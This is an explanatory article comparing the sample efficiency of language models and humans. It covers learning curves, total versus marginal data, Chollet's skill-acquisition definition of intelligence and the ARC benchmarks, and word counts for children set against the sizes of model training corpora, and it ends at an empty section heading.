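# Sample efficiency of skill acquisition in language models and humans

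## What sample efficiency is and what counts as a sample

Sample efficiency measures how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers mostly use it to compare training methods, but it applies to any learner whose practice we can count, such as a child learning words, a mouse in a maze, or a chess program. Much of the recent debate about it compares people with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network predicts text well. It processes and produces text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

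Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. This ratio compares only their inputs. Comparing how efficiently they learn also requires choosing which skill to test, what level of skill to require, and how far back in the learner's history to start counting input.

### The learning curve

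Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, give the usual definition: the amount of data a learning system requires to attain a chosen level of performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, writes it as a fraction:

Sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

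Sample efficiency is defined for a particular task and score, so a learner has no sample efficiency in general. Dorner fixes the score and counts the samples needed to reach it, rather than fixing the number of samples and comparing scores, because twice as many samples has a clear meaning and twice as many points in a video game may not. Some writers prefer the name "data efficiency". Lower numbers are better for a related measure, "sample complexity", which is one reason *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) avoids that term. The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence itself as efficiency at acquiring skills.

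A learning curve plots performance against the number of examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the syllables the person had studied, but machine learning researchers usually test on examples the learner has not seen, so memorising the answers does not help.

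Two hypothetical learners sort photographs of birds. Learner A reaches 80% accuracy after 50 examples and learner B after 5,000, so A is 100 times as sample-efficient at that threshold. At 90%, A's advantage shrinks to a factor of four, because A needs 2,000 examples and B needs 8,000. A never reaches 95%, while B does after 12,000 examples, so anyone who needed that accuracy would have to choose B despite its much lower efficiency at 80%.

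Viering and Loog point out that no single number can summarise two learning curves that cross. Researchers often choose among learning algorithms by dropping those that do worse on small samples. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, shows that this method finds the best algorithm less often when the algorithms' curves tend to cross.

Even when one learning curve stays ahead of another, the ratio of samples needed can change with the performance level at which they are compared. *Realistic Actor-Critic* compares methods of training a simulated four-legged robot. The new method needed 21,000 steps to reach a score of 1,000, while one older method needed 185,000, a ratio of 8.8. The ratio was 16.8 at a score of 3,000 and 12.3 at 6,000. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compares two datasets for teaching one small language model to use software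 tools. A thousand samples from the new dataset matched 3,400 from the other, and 2,000 matched 4,800, so the ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.4. The model was the same in both cases, so the number of samples needed depends on the training material as well as the learner, just as a good textbook would change the number a person needs.

### How a language model gains a skill

A language model can improve at a task in at least five ways, only some of which permanently change the model.

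- Pretraining comes first. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm nudges the weights towards better predictions. The weights change.
- In post-training, developers go on adjusting the weights with demonstrations and rewards. One form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model attempt tasks whose answers a program can check, then makes the successful attempts more likely. The weights change here as well.
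- In-context learning uses material in the prompt, such as a few solved examples or a manual. The weights stay as they were, and the improvement lasts only while the material is in view. Developers now package such material as "skills", files of instructions that, as *Prompt2Skill* (2026) describes, go into the prompt when a specialised task comes up.
- Reasoning at test time adds no examples at all. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, so it can propose a rule, check it against the examples it has and try another. The weights do not change.
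- Test-time training updates the weights on the examples of the very task at hand, often in a temporary copy of the model. The weights change, though perhaps only until the next task.

The fast ways of learning depend on the slow ones. Botvinick and colleagues describe a neural network that trains on a long series of related tasks while its weights change too slowly to solve any one of them. The weights come to encode what the tasks have in common, and eventually the network's moment-to-moment activity carries out a learning procedure that handles new tasks quickly. In-context learning seems to work the same way on a much larger scale. Botvinick and colleagues compare their network to an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, for six rounds before getting a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only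 one try with a new pair to know which object to pick.

### Total data and marginal data

Harlow's monkeys needed one try to learn which object to choose in a new pair, but only after hundreds of earlier pairs had taught them how the task worked. That one try is marginal data, the additional data that an already trained or educated learner needs for one new skill. The earlier pairs are part of total data, which is everything a learner has encountered since birth or, for a model, since its weights were random.

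An adult programmer and a pretrained model that are both about to learn Cangjie, a programming language Huawei released in June 2024, have already seen very different amounts of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimates that a person hears or sees about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to some 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Measured by total data, the adult is the more efficient learner by a factor of at least 50,000.

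In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let models search the Cangjie manual and run trial code for at most 15 turns per problem, without changing their weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3% of 155 programming problems from memory and 63% with the manual and compiler. Qwen3-Max went from 8% to 74%. The study did not test people, but if the adult had to read the whole manual and write a hundred practice programs to do as well, the model would be more sample-efficient on marginal data, since it used at most 15 lookups and trial runs per problem.

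That verdict is fragile for two reasons. First, the model began each problem afresh, whereas the adult would keep what the first few problems taught. Across all 155 problems, the model was allowed 2,325 turns. Second, "new" is hard to define. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the Cangjie problems before it saw any of the manual. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model wrote a valid program from memory on one set of tasks in FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra, but one model completed 47% of a different set of more self-contained problems.

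The result also depends on how the model learns. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tried to teach older models two young programming languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Examples and documentation in the prompt helped less than further pretraining on roughly 14 to 28 million tokens of code in the language. Training on 14 million tokens, the length of about a hundred novels, raised scores on a set of hard problems from around 1% to only about 15%. Adding the weight changes that make a model follow instructions raised them past 25%. The models were weaker than those Shen and colleagues used and the problems were harder, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. They do help explain why people disagree. Patel's complaint that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a programming language, while an educated person does not,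 is about learning that changes the weights, whereas someone who has watched a model work from a manual has seen in-context learning.

The two counts are also connected, because training on more total data can reduce the marginal data needed to learn a new skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this by training chess models without the training signal for one skill, answering a check, and then restoring it. The models that had progressed furthest reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needs, or 3 to 7.5% counting the warm-up steps before the signal returned. As a control, they scrambled the rule so that the correct answers no longer matched real escapes from check. The scrambled rule was no harder than the true one for an untrained model to learn, but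 the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as they needed for the true rule, so their earlier training helped most where the new skill fitted what they had already learned.

Marosi and Antal repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model (a parameter is roughly the same as a weight) that had seen only 3% of the usual text about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for a model trained on the full text. After they restored the missing text, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that training from scratch had required. The threshold matters here too, since closing half the gap is a lenient target. After additional training equal to 13% of its original tokens, the model still trailed slightly on a test of writing Rust functions, where 37% of its programs compiled, against 41%.

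### Data against compute, energy and money

Learning requires compute, the amount of arithmetic a training run performs, as well as data, and developers can often use more compute to reduce the data they need. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much models could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. They trained on the text many times, penalised large weights up to 30 times as heavily as usual to stop the models memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Each extra model requires more compute but does not increase the token count. The researchers estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, though a single small model that learned from a group of eight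 kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Using more compute in place of new data brings diminishing returns. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, but that the gains from further passes shrink quickly. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, find that compute replaces data less well as models grow and as the data supply increases.

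This matters for the comparison with people because developers have had abundant text and little reason to use less of it. The number of tokens a frontier model was trained on is therefore an upper limit on the number it needed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reasonably relies on this point. Still, a fivefold saving would only reduce a ratio of 50,000 to 10,000.

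Video game systems show that data requirements, total data use and training time can change in different directions. Dorner found that the data needed to match DQN, a 2015 system that played Atari games, halved about every 11 months. Over the same period, the data used by the most ambitious projects rose from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. More data didn't always mean longer training, since DQN took 9.5 days to process its 200 million frames, while MuZero in 2019 took 12 hours to process 20 billion. The financial cost of training per use depends on how widely a skill is used. Patel notes that a developer can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of sessions, which no human apprentice can do.

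### Words, bits, hours and attempts

A standard Atari test allows a program 100,000 actions. Each action lasts four frames, so this equals 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Converting between units is easy within one game but much harder elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts (complete attempts) at a single problem that a student would work once or twice. These rollouts amount to one sample if the researcher counts problems, or hundreds or thousands if the researcher counts attempts.

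Whether a child or a language model has had more experience can depend on the unit. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares the roughly 100 million words that a 12-year-old has met with training texts of up to 40 trillion tokens, which gives the model about 300,000 times as much experience. But when the essay counts bits and includes vision, it estimates that the child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the model's text contains. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, so the 15-fold figure is rough. Even converting words to tokens requires an assumption. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a nominal 1.3 tokens per word and treats its own comparison with children as good only to an order of magnitude.

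In *Learning, fast and slow*, Meister (2022) tried to put many tasks on one scale by counting the bits of relevant information a learner gains per trial. A child who learns to point to the kangaroo in an alphabet book of 26 animals gains 4.7 bits. Meister counts only this marginal information and leaves out everything the child had to know beforehand. A mouse learns about 10 bits from 10 rewards in a labyrinth, but only a fraction of one bit from 5,000 rewards when it is strapped into a box and has to tell two images apart. Across the tasks Meister surveyed, rates differ about ten-thousandfold, which is as large as the lower estimate of the gap between children and language models, so a comparison based on one task could fall almost anywhere in that range.

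People compare the sample efficiency of language models and humans because the answer affects what they expect of AI. Some forecasters see the gap as an obstacle that current methods may not overcome, while *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of it comes from unfair comparisons and that familiar techniques can close much of the rest.

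## Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and what it saw while learning. AI researchers at the time mostly judged progress by skill, such as whether a program could beat a champion at Go. Chollet objected that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task without building a system that learns well.

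A developer can write skill directly into a program. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer can list the best reply to each one. The resulting program never loses, though it has learned nothing and cannot play any other game. In larger games, data can replace this list. Given enough recorded games, a program that finds the most similar past position and copies the winner's move will play well, and more recordings will make it play better. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet later co-founded, describes this as buying skill on its web page *ARC-AGI Series*, and warns that it hides how well a system generalises by itself.

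In people, skill is often a good sign of intelligence. Someone who plays chess well learned it with the same brain they use for everything else, so we can guess that they could learn other hard things too. We can't make the same guess about a machine built to play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) observed in *Universal Intelligence* that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

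### Levels of generalisation

Generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations that differ from those it has already met, and Chollet distinguishes several degrees of it. The noughts-and-crosses program has none, since its author dealt with every position in advance. A program trained on thousands of photographs of cats shows local generalisation if it can recognise a cat in a new photograph of the same kind.

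Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations nobody planned for. A common example is Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the learner has met before. Chollet's examples of it are all biological, with humans well ahead of other animals.

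Chollet wants tests to measure "developer-aware" generalisation, which means using tasks that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. A task can be new to a system but familiar to its developer. For example, if a programmer knows that a test will contain rotated shapes and writes a routine for rotating them, the system will pass even though it has never seen a rotated shape. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies Chollet's rule by excluding systems specially prepared for the test from its official rankings. It compares the remaining systems with a person who walks into a testing centre for the first time.

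### The terms of the definition

Chollet formally defines intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. A task presents situations, takes responses and scores them. The scope is the set of tasks on which we want to judge the system. The system trains on a task and in doing so produces what Chollet calls a skill program, a self-contained procedure for doing that task. For example, if the system is a chess student, the skill program is the way she plays at the end of the course.

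The skill threshold is the score that the finished skill program must reach in a final evaluation. It corresponds to the chosen level of performance in the usual definition of sample efficiency. The curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training.

Chollet puts priors and experience on one scale by using a measure of information from computer science, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with a string of a trillion zeros, which contains very little information because a program of a line or two can print it with a loop. By contrast, the shortest program that prints a trillion random digits is about as long as the digits themselves.

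A program that produces X can be shorter if it receives related information as input. For example, a program that produces the second edition of a textbook needs to contain only the changes if it receives the first edition. H(X) is the length of the shortest program that produces X, and H(X | Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces X when given Y as input. The difference, H(X) − H(X | Y), is the amount of information that Y contains about X.

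Chollet applies this to the solution of a task, by which he means the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that solution still missing when the learner has the shortest program that fits everything in training:

Generalisation difficulty = H(solution | best fit to the training) / H(solution)

Suppose a curriculum consists of the sums 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and 5 + 5 = 10, and the evaluation contains sums such as 4 + 7. The shortest program that gets the training sums right might double the first number. Doubling is little help with 4 + 7, so the generalisation difficulty is high. If the teacher adds 1 + 6 = 7 to the curriculum, doubling no longer works, and the shortest program that fits is probably addition. The difficulty drops to about zero, even though the evaluation has not changed.

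Priors are the share of the solution that the system holds before training starts:

Priors = [H(solution) − H(solution | system at the start)] / H(solution)

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step:

Experience = sum over all steps of [H(solution | system) − H(solution | system and new data)] / H(solution)

Information counts as experience only if it is relevant to the task and the system does not already have it. A thousand copies of an example the system has mastered add no experience. But if the system failed to retain the example, each repetition counts again, so experience, unlike priors, can exceed 1.

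Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

Intelligence over a scope = average over tasks of [task value × skill threshold × expected value of (generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience))]

The task value lets the tester weight some tasks more heavily than others. The expected value averages over possible curricula, weighted by their probability, and a curriculum that leaves the system short of the threshold contributes nothing. When calculating generalisation difficulty in this final formula, Chollet also counts the system's starting state as help, so the system gets no credit for what its developer built in.

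### A worked example

In an invented example, two systems, A and B, learn the same task and reach the same skill level. The task value and skill threshold are both set to 1. Both systems face a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and start with priors of 0.1. System A needs experience of 0.2, while B needs 1.1 because it keeps forgetting what it has seen.

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
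|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 |

The two systems would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure A is four times as intelligent. Extra priors lower the score just as extra experience does. If A had needed only 0.1 of experience because its developer had raised its priors to 0.2, its score would still be 2, provided the generalisation difficulty stayed the same.

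A third system, C, might contain the complete solution from the start. It would then have nothing to generalise to, so its generalisation difficulty and its intelligence score would both be zero, however well it performed. The same is true of the noughts-and-crosses program, and of a language model on any test whose answers were in its pretraining data.

### Why the tests assume only core knowledge

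Nobody can calculate a real learner's priors, so Chollet tries to make them equal across the learners being compared. If a person and a machine begin with the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, any difference in the skill they reach should come from how efficiently they use that knowledge and those examples. It is hard to find knowledge that every person shares and that a developer can also give to a machine.

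Chollet proposes that a test of intelligence should assume only core knowledge, a small set of concepts that the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others believe people are born with or acquire very early. Spelke and Katherine Kinzler list four systems of core knowledge, for objects, actions, number and space, and suggest there may be a fifth for social partners. The puzzles Chollet published with his paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), draw on much the same list. Because the list is explicit, developers know what knowledge they may build into a system without gaining an unfair advantage.

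By this reasoning, a test written in English would be a poor one because it would favour whoever had read more English. ARC Prize makes this point about people as well as machines, since someone who speaks no English would fail for reasons unrelated to their ability to learn. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, goes further. It uses no letters or digits, no pictures of recognisable things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The games are also meant not to resemble existing video games.

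Although these rules keep special knowledge out of the test, test-takers still have it. An adult has years of schooling and perhaps a lifetime of experience with games and diagrams. A pretrained language model has been trained on most of the public internet, which probably includes discussions of ARC. Most of this extra knowledge should be of little use if the puzzles are unfamiliar, so the comparison depends heavily on how novel they are.

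### Can anyone calculate the quantities?

The program lengths in Chollet's formulas are uncomputable because no procedure can find the shortest program for every possible result. A search may find shorter and shorter programs, but in general it cannot establish how much longer the best one so far is than the shortest. Gurevich (2024) discusses this and other problems in *On a measure of intelligence*, which is written as a dialogue. He also shows that generalisation difficulty can depend almost entirely on the programming language used to measure program length.

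Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but generalisation difficulty is a ratio of lengths, so a large enough constant can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, the missing part of a solution is 1 bit long and the whole solution is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 1/100. In another language, every length might be a million bits greater. The difficulty would then be 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, and a task that needed hardly any generalisation would seem to need nearly the maximum.

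How much this matters depends on the comparison. If the solution in the worked example is 1,000 bits long, the wordier language raises A's score from 2 to about 3,335 and B's from 0.5 to about 834, so A's score is still four times B's. The scores themselves are meaningless, but the ranking on that task stays the same. However, the change removes the contrast between easy and hard generalisation, so an average over many tasks could come out differently. Gurevich's student suggests fixing a single language with as little built into it as possible, and Gurevich agrees that this would work in principle.

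A definition may be useful even if nobody can compute it. Legg and Hutter, whose own definition of intelligence can't be computed either, compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random in this sense, yet statisticians test for randomness all the time. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every one.

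Chollet likewise treats the formula as a guide to building tests. He acknowledged in 2019 that he had not measured the generalisation difficulty of the ARC puzzles, and planned to estimate it from how well people did on them. The ARC-AGI-3 designers used program length as a rough check on novelty. They regarded two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. People rarely write the shortest possible program, but the programs they do write are good enough for catching near-duplicates.

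Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is not essential to Chollet's approach and serves mainly as inspiration. That seems right, so the case for the definition rests on Chollet's argument that enough built-in knowledge or training data can make a system highly skilled even if it generalizes poorly. That argument doesn't need a formula.

### Priors inside a pretrained model

To measure a language model's priors, we have to decide when the model "starts", a problem that was less pressing in 2019. If we start from random weights, its priors are close to zero and everything relevant in its training text counts as experience. If we start after pretraining, the same material counts as priors. These options correspond to the total and marginal counts of data described earlier, and the choice between them can change the score. Priors can never exceed 1, whereas experience has no upper limit, so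 a score that starts after pretraining doesn't reflect how inefficiently the model learned before then.

Even with an agreed starting point, nobody can determine from a model's billions of weights how much of a puzzle's solution they already contain. A model's output occasionally provides some evidence of what it was trained on. ARC files represent each colour as a number. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt did not mention the benchmark or give the colour code, but the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. The formula requires a measure of how much that material helped, which this evidence does not provide.

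The practical response is to keep the test tasks secret and make them differ from anything public. This limits what a developer can prepare for, but it doesn't measure the model's priors. People's priors are no easier to measure, because we cannot say how many bits of a puzzle's solution come from evolution and how many from childhood experience, such as playing with blocks.

### Compute

The formula does not account for how much computation a system uses. This is partly because it measures information by the length of a program, and a short program can take longer than the age of the universe to run. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess could write a short program that plays perfectly by searching every possible continuation. By this measure, a beginner who has just heard the rules already has nearly all the information needed for perfect play, even though most of the difficulty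 of chess lies in working out good moves from the rules.

Chollet anticipated the complaint in his 2019 paper, which lists other kinds of efficiency that a definition might include, such as computation, time, energy and risk. He chose information because he thought it the most useful focus for AI research at that point. The choice suits a comparison of how much data learners need, but it works less well for reasoning models, which can use large amounts of computation on a handful of examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

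ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes, and its designers present this count as a single measure that covers data, time, compute and risk. It can cover compute only loosely, because a model's reasoning steps do not count as actions. A system could think for a minute or a week before each move and get the same score. The ARC Prize Foundation does plot each run's cost next to its score, so readers can account for the difference.

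### Whose tasks count

Efficiency always depends on the set of tasks. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Chollet therefore chooses a set of tasks close to human life and accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. For example, he points out that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but poor at finding the longest one, although the two problems are computationally very similar.

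Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this concession is a contradiction in terms, because an ability limited to human tasks should not be called general. Their objection to the word is reasonable, but their proposal is close to Chollet's. They also want to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, but would include important tasks that people cannot do. Under a strictly human scope, a system that quickly learned to navigate by echolocation would get no credit for it.

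Legg and Hutter go to the opposite extreme and include every environment that a computer could simulate. Their measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in each environment, with less weight for more complicated ones:

Universal intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. The formula has no term for priors or experience. A slow learner loses points only because it misses rewards while it is learning, and an agent with the right knowledge built in would lose none. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore scores performance across environments, while Chollet's scores how little information a system needs to reach a given performance. Legg and Hutter give humans no special status in their measure, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than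 some existing learning algorithms.

Another objection is to using ARC puzzles to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes the criticism that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack some real ability. This reply is reasonable for failures but much weaker for successes, because by Chollet's own argument a developer can achieve skill at ARC puzzles, as at chess, through built-in knowledge or extensive training rather than efficient learning.

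Some critics doubt that intelligence is the right name for what Chollet defines. Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, about the definition. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad for any model to match. Gurevich takes a milder view, that efficient learning is clearly one sign of intelligence, though probably not all of it. Comparing sample efficiency doesn't require settling this question, because it is useful to know how much data a learner needs even if that isn't a measure of intelligence.

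### From intelligence to AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation now uses this idea to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2026 it described AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The popular definition of AGI is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. The foundation considers that a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence, since developers could reach it by adding one skill after another, however inefficiently.

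The new wording is stricter than the 2019 formula in one respect. Chollet's formula averages over tasks, so a system could make up for learning a few things slowly by learning most things much faster than people do. If AGI means acquiring *any* human skill as efficiently as a human, a system doesn't qualify if people can still learn even one skill from less practice. The foundation's tests cannot check every skill, and a system beats ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on average across all the private games, so it could beat the test without meeting the definition.

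## Learning a language: children's input and models' training text

Language is a convenient skill for comparing people with models because both learn it from other people's words, which researchers can count. Children become fluent after hearing tens of millions of words, while developers train models on tens of trillions. Frank offers three possible reasons for the difference, none of which a word count measures: innate knowledge, the sights and sounds that accompany the words children hear, and the conversations they take part in.

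### How many words a child hears

Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children between two months and four years old hear a few million words from adults each year. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* extends that rate to age 12, for a total of tens of millions of words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears, round the total up to 100 million by age 13.

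The number of words children hear varies widely between homes. Frank estimates that they hear at most about a million words a month, and at least about 100,000 if the people around them talk little. A five-year-old has therefore heard between 6 million and 60 million words. Reading matters more later on. Someone who reads two or three books a week takes in roughly another 10 million words a year, and may have reached a total of 400 million by the age of 20.

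The densest recordings so far fall within these limits. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes how cameras and microphones recorded 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. Software then found the minutes in which someone spoke near the infant and transcribed them. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on eight of the children, reports transcripts of 6 million to 27 million words per child, or very roughly 2 million to 10 million a year. These totals miss whatever the child heard outside the recorded rooms. They are also uncertain because homes are noisy. When two people transcribed the same half-minute of sound, their versions differed by about half the words.

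### From word counts to ratios

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes publish the size of their training text. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. At the nominal 1.3 tokens per word, these totals range from about 11.5 trillion to 31 trillion words. The ratios to the human totals are as follows.

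| Person | Words heard or read | Ratio for 15 trillion tokens | Ratio for 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower limit | 6 million | 1.9 million | 5.1 million |
| Five-year-old, upper limit | 60 million | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| 13-year-old, BabyLM's round figure | 100 million | 115,000 | 310,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 29,000 | 77,000 |

Frank's 2023 estimate was lower, at three to five orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000 to 100,000). It used the same human estimates, but the models were trained on less text. GPT-3 learned from 500 billion tokens, and the corpora in the table are 30 to 80 times as large. Corpora have grown because more text makes a model more capable, even when it already writes fluent English, and not because models have become worse at learning.

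The same growth has made a popular comparison out of date. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is 1.1 trillion words, close to the size of the training text for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Hearing 40 trillion tokens at a million words a month would take about 2.6 million years.

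### Models trained on a child's ration of words

A model may have needed less text than it was trained on, so BabyLM tests how far a model can get with much less. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* gives a trillion words or more for a typical language model. Since everyone in a track has the same word limit, differences in score should come from the choice of text, the network design and the training method.

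Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, without having to explain the rule or write anything. Guessing would score 50%.

Models trained on small amounts of text can do well on tests like these. The organisers reported that the winning entries in the first round, in 2023, outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winners used LTG-BERT, a redesigned version of Google's 2018 model BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. In 2024 the best entry combined this training method with ordinary next-word prediction. The organisers also found that entries scored higher the more compute they used, so part of the improvement came from doing more computation on the same text. The 2025 rules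 limited entrants to ten passes over their text and added a track in which a model can learn by interacting with a teacher.

The gap in total data nearly closes for grammatical judgement, but it may not close at all for other abilities. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-sized amounts of text produce incoherent text at best and cannot learn from a prompt, whereas even a child who hears little talk at home can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. A factor of 100,000 may be about right for flexible reasoning about new tasks and far too large for subject-verb agreement, such as knowing that keys "are" missing. As of 2026, BabyLM's tests still focus heavily on grammar, so it is hard to say how large the gap is for other kinds of linguistic knowledge.

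Researchers have also used BabyLM to test the idea that children learn quickly because adults simplify the early material. Many entrants in 2023 tried a curriculum, for example by putting short or simple sentences first, but few gained much from it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites this as a reason to doubt that curricula explain human efficiency, and adds that adults become fluent faster by immersion than in a classroom. Studies that train models on child-directed speech, the simplified way adults talk to small children, have had mixed results. In some, the models learned particular points of syntax faster, while in others they did no better than models trained on Wikipedia or failed to learn rules that depend on sentence structure.

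These results are stronger evidence against the benefit of ordering the material than against the benefit of a parent's help. A curriculum for a model is usually a fixed text sorted in advance, which doesn't reproduce the way a parent responds to a child. When a child says "doggie", a parent can answer "yes, the doggie's asleep", a sentence that fits what the child has just noticed and can nearly say.

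### Counting what children see

A child who hears "dog" is often looking at one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tried to put a number on this in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, which *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* works through. LeCun multiplied the number of fibres in the two optic nerves by a transmission rate and by the time a four-year-old has been awake:

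2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours ≈ 1.15 petabytes

At two bytes per token, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up 20 terabytes, so on these figures a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data as the model. By age 12, the child's total would be about 4 petabytes (4,000 terabytes).

The essay then corrects two of the inputs. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human optic nerve fibre carries about 10 *bits* per second, an eighth of LeCun's 10 bytes. LeCun also counted both eyes in full, although they see nearly the same scene. The essay credits the second eye with only 20% more information. For a 12-year-old, who has been awake for about 200 million seconds, the sum becomes:

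1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is 300 terabytes, less than a tenth of the original figure. The model's figure also changes, to 80 terabytes for forty trillion tokens at two bytes each, so the child receives about four times as much data. But text is predictable, and by the essay's estimate a token carries only about 4 bits of information. That reduces the corpus to 20 terabytes, which gives the essay's 15-fold ratio of the child's data to the model's.

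That figure overstates the child's input relative to the model's, because the calculation removes most of the repetition from the text but only some of it from what the child sees. It also leaves out the images and video that many frontier models train on, as one reader objected in a comment on the essay.

Patel gets a very different result in *The data black hole at the center of AI* by counting in tokens. By that count, all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, so a frontier model still gets roughly a thousand times as much data. For 100 billion tokens to cover 300 terabytes, each would have to represent about 24,000 bits, compared with 4 bits for a token of text. Neither conversion rate is obviously wrong, since a glance at a kitchen contains many bits, but a child may learn from it only that the cup is on the table.

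### People who cannot see or hear

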